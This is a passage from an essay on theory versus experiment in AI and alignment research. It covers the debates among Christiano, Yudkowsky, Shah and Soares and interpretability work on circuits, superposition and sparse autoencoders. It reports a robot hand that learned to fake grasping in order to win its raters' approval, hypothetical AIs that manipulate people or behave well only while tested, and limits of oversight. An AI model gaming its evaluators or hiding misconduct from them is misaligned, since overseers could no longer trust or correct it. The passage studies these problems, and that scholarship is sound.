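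Shibani Santurkar and three colleagues at MIT tested the explanation in 2018, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They added random noise straight after the normalisation and changed it at every step, so that the signals shifted more than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained faster than the one without normalisation. They suggested that the method helps by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights move, so that each step is a better guide to the next. The technique therefore worked for years while its users had a mistaken, or at least badly incomplete, theory of why it worked. That supports both LeCun's faith in practice, described below, and Rahimi's complaint about explanations.

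Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook, replied within days. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the charge of alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the aerodynamics of flight. He wrote that theorists like simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become useful. He compared Rahimi to someone who criticises James Watt for not being Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics.

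LeCun also complained that for more than ten years the field had neglected neural networks in favour of inferior methods that came with mathematical guarantees. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. His examples of such methods included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had just won the award.

LeCun's reply is strong as history of method, because researchers who had waited for a theory would have missed the most successful technique in the field. But his examples are less reassuring about whether a system can be trusted. Steam boilers burst for much of the nineteenth century and killed many people. Engineers could learn from the explosions because each one did limited damage and there was always another boiler to improve. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the exchange,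 likens alchemy to cryptography before Claude Shannon and the discovery of public-key methods. That comparison favours Rahimi, because a cipher can seem to work perfectly until someone breaks it.

In 2017 LeCun called theoretical understanding a good thing that had yet to catch up, but he has since gone further. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he presents AI models that make accurate predictions but do not necessarily "explain anything" as a new way of doing science. He has in mind systems such as sand piles and complicated materials, whose behaviour nobody can usefully reduce to a few equations. These resemble Marr's second type of problem, with a trained network used in place of the missing theory. LeCun still values compact descriptions, and wants machines to learn which details to discard, as physicists do when they describe a gas by its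 pressure and temperature rather than its molecules.

### The Bitter Lesson and a revised sentence

In March 2019, Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that the biggest lesson of seventy years of AI was that general methods that use growing computing power were the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He recommended two such methods, search and learning. Researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first, but later held them back. Sutton's examples were chess and Go, where massive search and learning beat programs full of human strategy, and speech and vision, where statistical learning beat hand-made rules.

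Cyc, with its hand-entered axioms, is the sort of project Sutton warned against. But his essay doesn't support the neats either, because he called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He wanted researchers to build in only the methods that could find this complexity. Robin Hanson had complained to Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI systems had far too little content, and under Sutton's approach they would get that content by learning.

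Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, replied to Sutton within a week that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. People had designed the layout of the successful vision networks so that they treat a cat on the left of a picture like a cat on the right, and people had also labelled the training pictures. Brooks was right about this, though the knowledge they supplied was much less detailed than what a builder of expert systems would have entered. The later success of language models, which learn mostly by predicting unlabelled text, supports Sutton's view.

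The fourth edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, dated 2021, keeps the remark about a victory of the neats, but adds that the emphasis on deep learning "may represent a resurgence of the scruffies". This one tentative sentence does not support the claim in some later accounts that the two men changed their minds. It is reasonable as a remark about method, since engineers find the right size, settings and data for a network largely by trial, although the training algorithm itself is as neat as anything in the field.

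### Prosaic alignment

Alignment researchers had to decide whether to work directly on networks like these, since powerful AI might come from them. Paul Christiano, who later led a team on aligning language models at OpenAI, argued that they should. In a 2016 blog post, "Prosaic AI Alignment", he considered the possibility that people would build AI as capable as a person without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, perhaps by making existing methods much larger. He thought this likely enough to prepare for, and pointed out that researchers could start at once because the methods already existed.

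Christiano disagreed with MIRI about the structure of good reasoning as well as about timing. MIRI's researchers hoped that reasoning which looks messy might turn out to follow simple principles, and that people could understand why an AI built on those principles acted as it did. Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be as messy as biology, and thought the success of deep learning suggested that machines would do better to learn them. He also noted that safety researchers were a small minority and unlikely to invent the best AI by themselves, so he wanted a way to turn whatever worked into an aligned version that worked nearly as well. Nobody would then have a strong reason to prefer the unaligned version.

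Christiano searched for it much as a mathematician would. He believed that almost every technical problem is either solvable or impossible for some clear reason, so he proposed a solution, looked for a reason why no solution of that kind could work, and repeated the process. He thought even failure would be useful, because a clear proof of impossibility could persuade developers to cooperate in holding back. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who was less hopeful than either side, doubted that Christiano would get such a proof. Dai thought efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs but may take far longer to build than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons that no theorem would capture.

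One of Christiano's ideas was to check an AI's decisions very thoroughly but rarely. Suppose an AI takes one second over each decision, and people spend a day examining one decision in a million. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this adds less than a tenth of a second of human work per decision on average. The reviewers can also use other AI systems to help. This works very well for correcting frequent faults, but it is unlikely to catch a single disastrous act in time, because the act has a one-in-a-million chance of being reviewed and will probably be over before the reviewers finish.

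In 2017 Christiano, with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed how to train a system on human judgement when nobody can write down the goal. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score *r*, with

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = e^*r*(*A*) / (e^*r*(*A*) + e^*r*(*B*))

If two clips scored 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first was 73%. The robot then learned to act in ways that raised its score. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, it could do a backflip, which the researchers did not know how to specify as a formula.

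In another of their experiments, a robot hand being trained to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers noticed, added lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge, and retrained the hand. The incident supports both sides, because experiment found and repaired a fault that no one had predicted, but the system had learned to get its judges' approval without doing the task, and the repair depended on the judges eventually being able to see the difference.

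### The laboratories adopt the experimental method

OpenAI used the same technique on language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human ratings, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That August it described its approach to alignment as "iterative" and "empirical", meaning that it would try to align highly capable systems and learn what worked. It planned to train AI on human feedback, then to train AI that helps people judge other AI, and eventually to have AI do alignment research. In February 2023 OpenAI added that releasing weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which it had only one chance to get things right.

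Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, argued in its March 2023 "Core Views on AI Safety" that safety research needs close contact with the most advanced models, because some problems appear only in them. The company considered that alignment might be easy, hard but feasible, or practically impossible, so it did not assume that experiments would be enough. Researchers would learn from the experiments themselves how far to rely on them. If alignment proved practically impossible, the company said, its job would be to supply the evidence and raise the alarm.

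The approach assumes that today's networks resemble future dangerous ones. *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top*, an essay by a researcher who doubted that current algorithms would lead to general AI, argues that the burden of proof grows as the work becomes more specific. A method for analysing any neural network may well remain useful after designs change, but a study of how to phrase requests to GPT-3 probably won't. According to the essay, abstract work depends on an equally uncertain assumption, that future systems will have particular goals or ways of making decisions. The essay also gives the hypothetical example of someone in the 1920s who worried that people might one day harness the energy of the stars. The worry was justified, but that person could have done little about nuclear safety before physicists had developed quantum mechanics.

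### "AI used to be a science"

Nate Soares of MIRI took the opposite view in 2023 in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He wrote that the field had once deserved to be called a science, because its researchers had tried to work out a theory of cognition. They failed, and most of their successors just train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He blamed this at least partly on the bitter lesson, which suggests that the fastest route to powerful AI will reveal little about how AI works inside, though it doesn't imply that there is nothing to learn. He praised people who study the insides of networks, and thought the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI were dim without a science of artificial minds.

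Soares slightly overstated how scientific AI had been. Newell had noted complaints in 1982 that AI had no real theory, and few of the papers in Cohen's 1990 survey contained any hypothesis or prediction. A commenter on Soares's essay also found it odd that AI should have become less scientific once there were working machine minds to study. Still, the ambition to understand minds had certainly been more common in the past, and Soares was right that it no longer drove the field.

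The first of Soares's three obstacles is that understanding a system also helps people improve it. He expected that anyone who looked in detail at how a language model produces its answers would find a mass of coincidences and improvised tricks. Untangling them would make the model easier to aim and more capable, and he guessed that the gains in capability would come first. He was thus neat in wanting a full understanding of these systems for assurance, but rather scruffy in expecting the networks that training produces to be an "incredible mess".

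Soares's second obstacle is that regulators would have to tell real solutions from false ones. He thought this would be hard but possible if several teams had shown that they understood current systems. They could show it by hand-coding small programs to do things that only trained networks could do before, or by predicting strange failures. This is a stricter version of Cohen's test, that we understand a system when we can predict how changes will affect it. Soares expected regulators to hear instead that a model seldom says bad words or has not yet learned to deceive anyone, and he saw no way for them to judge between such claims.

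The third obstacle is that even a good theory must eventually work on the first attempt that matters. Soares compared this to testing a future dictator by making him pretend to rule a town. The townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he will do once he commands an army. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for two centuries but would misdirect a probe travelling near the speed of light, and the only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

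The same critic brought up the Wright brothers, whom people sometimes cite as having solved steering before they added power. According to the critic, they mostly worked on making better gliders. They found that much of the published data on wings was wrong, collected their own, and solved control once a glider flew well enough for them to study it. This is good evidence that theory alone would not have been enough. It also supports Soares's first obstacle, since control and performance improved together. The brothers could risk crashing because they flew at low speed over sand.

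### Can people learn from the failures that come first?

In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky had argued about this in writing with Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, with Soares joining in. Shah suggested training an AI on human judgements across many situations in which it was too weak to do harm, and hoping that it would behave equally well when it became powerful. He thought there was no strong reason to expect either success or failure.

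Yudkowsky expected this approach to fail. He predicted that a system powerful enough to transform the world would face choices unlike any in its training, and that its skill at reaching goals would carry over to them but its "corrigibility", its willingness to accept correction and shutdown, would not. Soares argued that almost every training task rewards the general habits of effective planning, which have a simple mathematical core, whereas human values have no simple boundary and training targets them much less directly. Shah answered that a good deal of human value is present in internet text and people's ratings, and that novelty alone is weak evidence of failure, since a robot that has practised only on blue cars can probably drive a red one.

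Yudkowsky also argued that ordinary training could not correct the worst mistakes. Developers cannot ask an AI for a billion designs for microscopic machines, label the ones that wiped out humanity as bad, and adjust the weights, because the first such design would leave nobody to do the labelling. He also described how an earlier warning might be wasted. In his example, a laboratory catches its AI manipulating people and knows that something is wrong, but the only available fixes suppress the behaviour without removing its cause, and competitors are catching up.

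Shah then accepted that if the first AI too powerful to control is misaligned, there will be no second attempt. He mostly rejected the separate claim that work on weaker, controllable systems reveals almost nothing about that first uncontrollable one. He could see three arguments for this claim: weaker systems may lack the essential part of general intelligence, they may behave well only until they are strong enough to stop doing so, or progress may be so fast that there is little time to study the most informative ones. Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach something. The founders of AI had hoped in 1955 to make major progress in one summer, and their failure taught them that the problem was harder than they thought, but not how to build a thinking machine by 1957.

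Christiano made the same distinction in June 2022, in a response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for despair. He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he accused Yudkowsky of often going from this to claiming that nobody can learn from experiments beforehand. That is a fair criticism of some of Yudkowsky's rhetoric, but not of his reply to Shah. Once the two claims are separated, the remaining disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weak systems will still be true of strong ones.

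The dispute is hard to settle by evidence. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would grow more pessimistic as they saw their ideas fail, but withdrew the offer when he realised that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind would kill everyone, so the winner could not collect. Yudkowsky based his predictions on an abstract account of what any effective planner must be like, and Ngo had asked for evidence that this account was precise enough to predict anything. Ngo compared it with the financier George Soros's theory of "reflexivity", which seems able to explain a great deal after the event. Yudkowsky answered that his ideas were more like probability theory than like Newton's theory of gravity. He argued that nobody expects probability theory to predict a new planet, and that the proper question is whether the world fits the mathematics.

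Ngo's request was reasonable. Probability theory has exact definitions, so people can check whether it applies to a case, and Yudkowsky had no comparably exact account of the planners he feared. But the lack of proof that experiments will mislead doesn't justify relying on them. Engineers learned from boiler failures because those failures were visible and survivable, had causes they could find, and resembled later ones. The robot hand met all these conditions. But failures would not be visible in a system that behaves well because it knows people are testing it, and they would not be survivable with an AI able to overpower its makers.

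The participants have since moved in different directions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares still maintain that engineers can practise only before an AI is able to kill them and must succeed once it is. They call the present state of the field alchemy, as Rahimi had. They no longer offer a research programme as the solution and instead ask for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Ngo left OpenAI in 2024, and by 2025 he was looking for a general theory of intelligent agents himself. Shah became the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The plan assumes that AI abilities will grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort behind them, so that researchers can test their methods as they go. In 2021 Shah had argued that this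 was likely.

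## 2017 to 2024: the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks

Soares expected people who looked closely inside a trained network to find a mess. Chris Olah at first expected the same. In 2017, while at Google, he and two colleagues published a way to generate pictures that make a chosen neuron in an image-recognition network respond strongly. In 2018 he began trying to explain such responses from the network's weights. By 2020 he was at OpenAI and had changed his mind. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that they had "expected to find something quite messy" in the connections between neurons, but had found "beautiful rich structures, often with symmetry to them".

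This research, called mechanistic interpretability, combines scruffy methods with a neat aim. Its practitioners study a network as a biologist studies an organism. They did not design its parts and have no theory from which to derive them, so they dissect the network, stimulate it and record what happens. Yet they hope, as a neat would, to find orderly parts that a person can describe briefly. A post that introduced *Zoom In* to alignment researchers described Olah as believing that machine learning should become more like the natural sciences and seek understanding above all. Abelson had advised starting from the scruffy side and working towards the neat, and this programme follows his advice quite closely.

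Researchers can also run experiments on a neural network that neuroscientists cannot run on a brain. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

### Features and circuits

Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative:

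1. Features are the basic units of a network, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

A direction here is a fixed, weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, such as 0.6 of one neuron plus 0.8 of another. The simplest direction is a single neuron. Olah's team modelled this list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The team thought it useful to state a strong view clearly even if part of it turned out to be just as wrong.

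Most of their evidence came from InceptionV1, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. One of its early layers contains neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different angle. The team tested this interpretation in seven ways. Pictures generated to excite one of these neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited it most. Artificial curves also excited it. When the team rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the one for the next angle started. The weights leading into the neuron had the shape of a curve, and the neurons that used its output detected things such as circles and spirals. Finally, the team set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original. Soares later asked anyone who claimed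 to understand a network for exactly this kind of evidence.

Other circuits were more elaborate. A car detector responded to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The network recognised dogs' heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibited each other before a later layer combined them. The team was surprised that training had found this method, since a cruder one that detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement could have worked.

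They wanted to make claims that others could prove wrong. They argued that if you understand a circuit, you should be able to predict what will change when you edit its weights. This is very nearly Cohen's test of whether we understand a system. The drawback is that each claim covers a tiny part of the network. They hoped researchers could eventually break down statements about a model's whole behaviour into statements about circuits, but they had not done so for any model.

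The evidence for the three claims was uneven. For the third, "Zoom In" offered only anecdotes, mainly that curve detectors and a few other simple features appeared in several vision networks. Even the curve detectors had many small incoming weights whose role nobody could explain. Neurons with several meanings were a more serious difficulty. One in InceptionV1 responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. InceptionV1 also had a clean car detector in one layer but spread the car feature in the next layer over neurons that mainly detected dogs. "Zoom In" called this superposition, and it became the main obstacle to the programme.

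### Addition on a circle

The most complete success came from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network was a transformer, the design behind modern language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. Tokens in a language model are words or parts of words, but in this network they were whole numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's, while ordinary neurons process each position separately. Heads and neurons together form a layer. Language models stack many layers, but this network had only one, with four heads and 512 neurons.

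There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add (113 × 113), and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon answered all of those correctly and nearly all the others wrongly, as a network that had memorised its examples would. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly to almost 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

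To see what the network had learned, imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. You can add *a* and *b* by turning the dial *a* marks and then *b* more, and anything beyond a full turn drops out, as the remainder requires. The network does this on five dials at once. On each, adding one to a number turns the dial by a different number of marks, *k*, which is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. With *w* = 2π*k*/113, the steps are:

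1. The embedding turns *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*), which give their positions on the dial.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these according to two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights turn the dial back by *c*:

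   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)
4. The network adds up the results from the five dials, and the answer with the highest total wins.

When *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so every dial has made a whole number of turns and each cosine is 1. If the dials count equally, the total is 5. One dial would not be enough in practice. For 100 + 50 on the dial with *k* = 14, the correct answer, 37, scores 1, but the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because it is eight steps away and eight steps of 14 marks make 112, one mark short of a full turn. Over all five dials, 45 scores only about 1.4.

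Nobody had designed or expected this method, so the researchers needed good evidence that the network used it. They first looked for waves in the embedding and found only six frequencies of any size. Later parts of the network used five of them. The ten sines and cosines that the method needs made up almost all of the weights from neurons to answers, with an error below 0.55%. Along the matching directions, the sines and cosines of *a* + *b* accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity. Of the 512 neurons, 433 individually followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

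Finally, they intervened on the network by replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and changed no answers. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse. Deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so what their account left out had been hurting performance slightly. When they removed the ten directions instead, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

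The network has about 226,000 weights, but its method can be described in half a page. This network, at least, has a neat structure. Marr gave the Fourier transform as an example of something with a compact theory, and the method the network learned is built from the same sine and cosine waves.

The analysis also revealed learning that accuracy tests had missed. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the five frequencies would do on their own at each stage of training. They found that the network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the trigonometric method over the next 8,000, while its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped when the training procedure, which penalises large weights, removed what the network had memorised. But the researchers worked out which frequencies to measure by studying the finished network, and they could not predict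 when the jump would come. They also warned that the work had taken a lot of manual effort and that their measures applied to one small task.

Later work made the result look less general in some ways and more general in others. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other researchers had found that different training settings could produce quite different mechanisms for the same sums, which casts doubt on the claim that similar circuits form everywhere. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime turn it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except zero is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, you add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. These networks had appeared to use every frequency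 at once, but that was a result of how they were analysed. Once researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remained. This is a good example of Marr's warning that failing to find a compact theory proves very little.

### Mary, John and a drink

Arithmetic has a short theory, so a network that does arithmetic may be unusually easy to explain. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, handles a task in ordinary English. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A person could write down a rule for this: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

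GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. To find out which heads mattered, the researchers used a method they called path patching. They ran the model on the sentence about Mary and John, and again on a version with three unrelated names. They then inserted one head's activity from the second run into the first along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the output. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the head had been sending useful information along that route. They started at the output and worked backwards.

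They identified 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Their output goes to other heads, which steer a third group, the "name movers", away from John, so the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. This closely matches the rule a person would write. But the network also contained parts that nobody would have put there. Two heads push against the correct answer, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is wrong. The researchers also disabled all three name movers together and were surprised that the circuit's performance fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over their role. The researchers suspected this came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any of them.

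To measure how much they had explained, the researchers compared the scores the model gives to the two names. The right name scored 3.56 higher on average, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". They then replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with its average, which removes information about particular names. The gap was still about 3.1, or 87% of the original.

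That figure makes the explanation look more complete than it is. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model's score, although it left out parts that the model can use. Wang and colleagues therefore set a harder test: if the explanation is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should affect both similarly. It did for heads chosen at random. But when the researchers searched for combinations that would affect the two most differently, they found some for which the circuit's gap and the model's gap differed by as much as 3.09, and they could not interpret any pattern in these combinations. They also left the ordinary neurons almost entirely unexplained, although the model could not do the task without them.

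If the model works by spotting repeated names, as the explanation holds, then repeating the correct name should confuse it. When the researchers added "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without it. They conceded that someone could have found such examples without knowing about the circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later reproduced the circuit in a larger version of GPT-2 and found that part of it does the more general job of copying an item from a list of options. This supports the hope that understanding one circuit will help with others.

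The explanation of GPT-2 small is much less complete than that of the addition network, where the parts left out slightly harmed performance. The GPT-2 small explanation covers only attention heads and one type of sentence, and it fails more demanding tests, even though the model was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading language models of 2022.

### More features than neurons

If each neuron had one meaning, researchers could at least list what a network represents. Olah, who had by then helped to found Anthropic, worked with colleagues there to find out why neurons don't each have one meaning. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues built networks small enough to understand completely, and trained them to compress a set of features into a smaller set of numbers and then recover the features.

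Suppose a network has to store two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, in a single number. It can store their difference, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and recover them as

*x*₁′ = max(0, *h*) and *x*₂′ = max(0, −*h*)

| Features | Stored number | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 and 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0 |

The arrangement fails only when both features are present. If each occurs 5% of the time, independently of the other, they occur together only 0.25% of the time. A network that used the number for only one feature would lose the other 5% of the time. Overlapping storage is therefore much better than this when features are rare, but worse when they are nearly always present.

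Trained networks learned such arrangements without any instruction. When a network had two numbers to represent five features that were always present, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Changes between arrangements were abrupt. A layer with hundreds of neurons has far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

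*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea of such packing to earlier research on how networks represent words. It also describes a result from signal processing that researchers have used to estimate the limit on packing. If *k* features out of *n* are active at a time, a standard method needs a list of at least roughly *k* log(*n*/*k*) numbers to recover them. For 100 active features out of a million, that is about a thousand numbers. A layer of ordinary size could then hold a million features, and no single neuron would show what any of them was.

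Elhage and colleagues cared about this mainly because of safety. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do things such as "deliberately deceive", and thought the most promising way was to reverse-engineer it completely by listing every feature it has. With a complete list, researchers could show that certain kinds of circuit do not exist, and might catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for. But they wrote that it was very unclear how much of what they had seen in toy models would carry over to real ones. They also had no satisfactory definition of a feature. They couldn't define features as concepts people understand, since a network might discover something about chemistry that nobody yet understands. They settled for properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

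### A dictionary for a network's activity

One response to superposition was to try to build networks without it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported that the Anthropic team had tried this and given it up. The team had forced networks to use very few neurons at a time, which removed the overlap, but single neurons still had several meanings. A small example shows why. Suppose exactly one of four features is present at a time, each equally often, and each calls for a different next word. A network with a single on-off neuron can use it to detect one feature, but must then guess among three words in three quarters of cases, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron instead switches on for two of the features, the network guesses between two words every time, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

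The alternative was to leave the network alone and untangle its activity afterwards with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. Let *x* be the list of activities in one layer at one token. An encoder calculates how strongly each feature *i* is present:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of weights, the dot means multiplying it with *x* item by item and adding up the results, and *b*ᵢ is one more adjustable number. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ, each in proportion to its strength, plus a constant *c*:

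*x*′ = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Training adjusts all of these to minimise

loss = |*x* − *x*′|² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises every feature in use, so that most features are off most of the time. If *λ* is 0.1, for example, using a feature at strength 2 adds 0.2 to the second term, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than that. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the second term by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. The list of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons.

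A low loss doesn't show that the features mean anything, and the team looked for a single measure of success but found none they trusted. They asked instead that people be able to describe when a feature is active, that changing its strength affect the output in a way that fits the description, and that the features together account for a good part of what the layer does.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

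Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries and studied one with 4,096 in detail.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text, but accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers held the feature at a high value, the model produced Arabic script. No single neuron matched the feature, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of languages other than English. The researchers also trained a second model from a different random start and found a closely matching feature in it, with a correlation of 0.91.

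They had picked this example because it was easy to check, so they also tested how typical it was. One of them scored 162 features and neurons for how well he could interpret them, without knowing which were which, and regarded a score above 8 as good. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not even form a guess. He was a member of the team and the sample was small, but the difference is large, and an automated test using Anthropic's model Claude gave a similar result. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

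To find out how much of the layer they had explained, the team replaced its activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They compared this with the damage from switching the layer off:

share recovered = 1 − (extra loss with the reconstruction ÷ extra loss with the layer off)

The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79%, and the largest dictionary 94.5%. The researchers advised readers to take these figures "with a significant grain of salt". They expected each further gain to need many more features. Some features might also still have several meanings when weakly active. There was also no obvious size at which to stop, because larger dictionaries split features into finer ones. The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and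 a larger one had many more.

Seven months later the same group published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), for which they trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

| | One-layer model, 2023 | Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the dictionary describes | 512 neurons | Activity halfway through the model |
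| Entries | 512 to 131,072 | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Reconstruction | 79% of the loss recovered with 4,096 entries, 94.5% with 131,072 | At least 65% of the variation in activity |
| Features active at a time | Few | Fewer than 300 on average |

The two reconstruction figures measure different things, so the table does not show a decline from 94.5% to 65%. In the larger model, one feature responds to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Many features respond to the same idea in several languages. Others are connected with lying, flattery, seeking power, and security flaws in code. Before this work, a common worry was that the method would fail on large models.

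The reconstruction still missed up to 35% of the variation in a single layer, and nobody knew how much of that mattered. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Even these were incomplete. Templeton and colleagues reported that Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but that they could find features for only about 60% of them. The dictionary also covered only one layer, and did not show how the model used the features or the circuits connecting that layer to the others.

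These dictionaries give mixed evidence on the question of structure. The dictionary of 4,096 features needs about 4.2 million weights to describe the activity of 512 neurons, so as a whole it is not a short description. It is useful for understanding one moment in the model's operation, because only a few entries are active at that moment. This does little to help show that a model will never do a certain thing, which requires considering every entry. In 2024 many researchers nevertheless saw a path from these results to complete reverse-engineering, but that hope weakened after further tests of sparse autoencoders gave disappointing results.

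### Segerie's objections

Critics had already asked how this research would help with safety. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, had published a long list of "theories of impact", ways interpretability might reduce the danger from AI. In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie tried to refute most of them in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He admitted that he had deliberately overstated some of his claims to start a discussion.

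One of Segerie's main targets was the hope that inspectors could detect deception by looking inside a model, even if its behaviour seemed perfect. He thought this was out of reach. He also objected to the plan of listing all a model's features and looking for dangerous ones, because a feature is not dangerous by itself. If part of a network responds to guns, the network may be dangerous, or it may simply be able to recognise a gun. Templeton and colleagues accepted much the same point nine months later, when they warned against reading too much into the deception features they had found, since a model can know about lies without being disposed to tell them.

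Segerie's other main criticism was of the idea that interpretability would help people predict what future systems will do. He complained that researchers had mostly used it to explain behaviour after the event. The best work of the period partly supports his complaint. The circuit found in GPT-2 led to a correct prediction about confusing sentences, but someone could have discovered the same thing by trial and error. The measures for the addition network revealed a hidden change under way, but only to people who had already taken the finished network apart.

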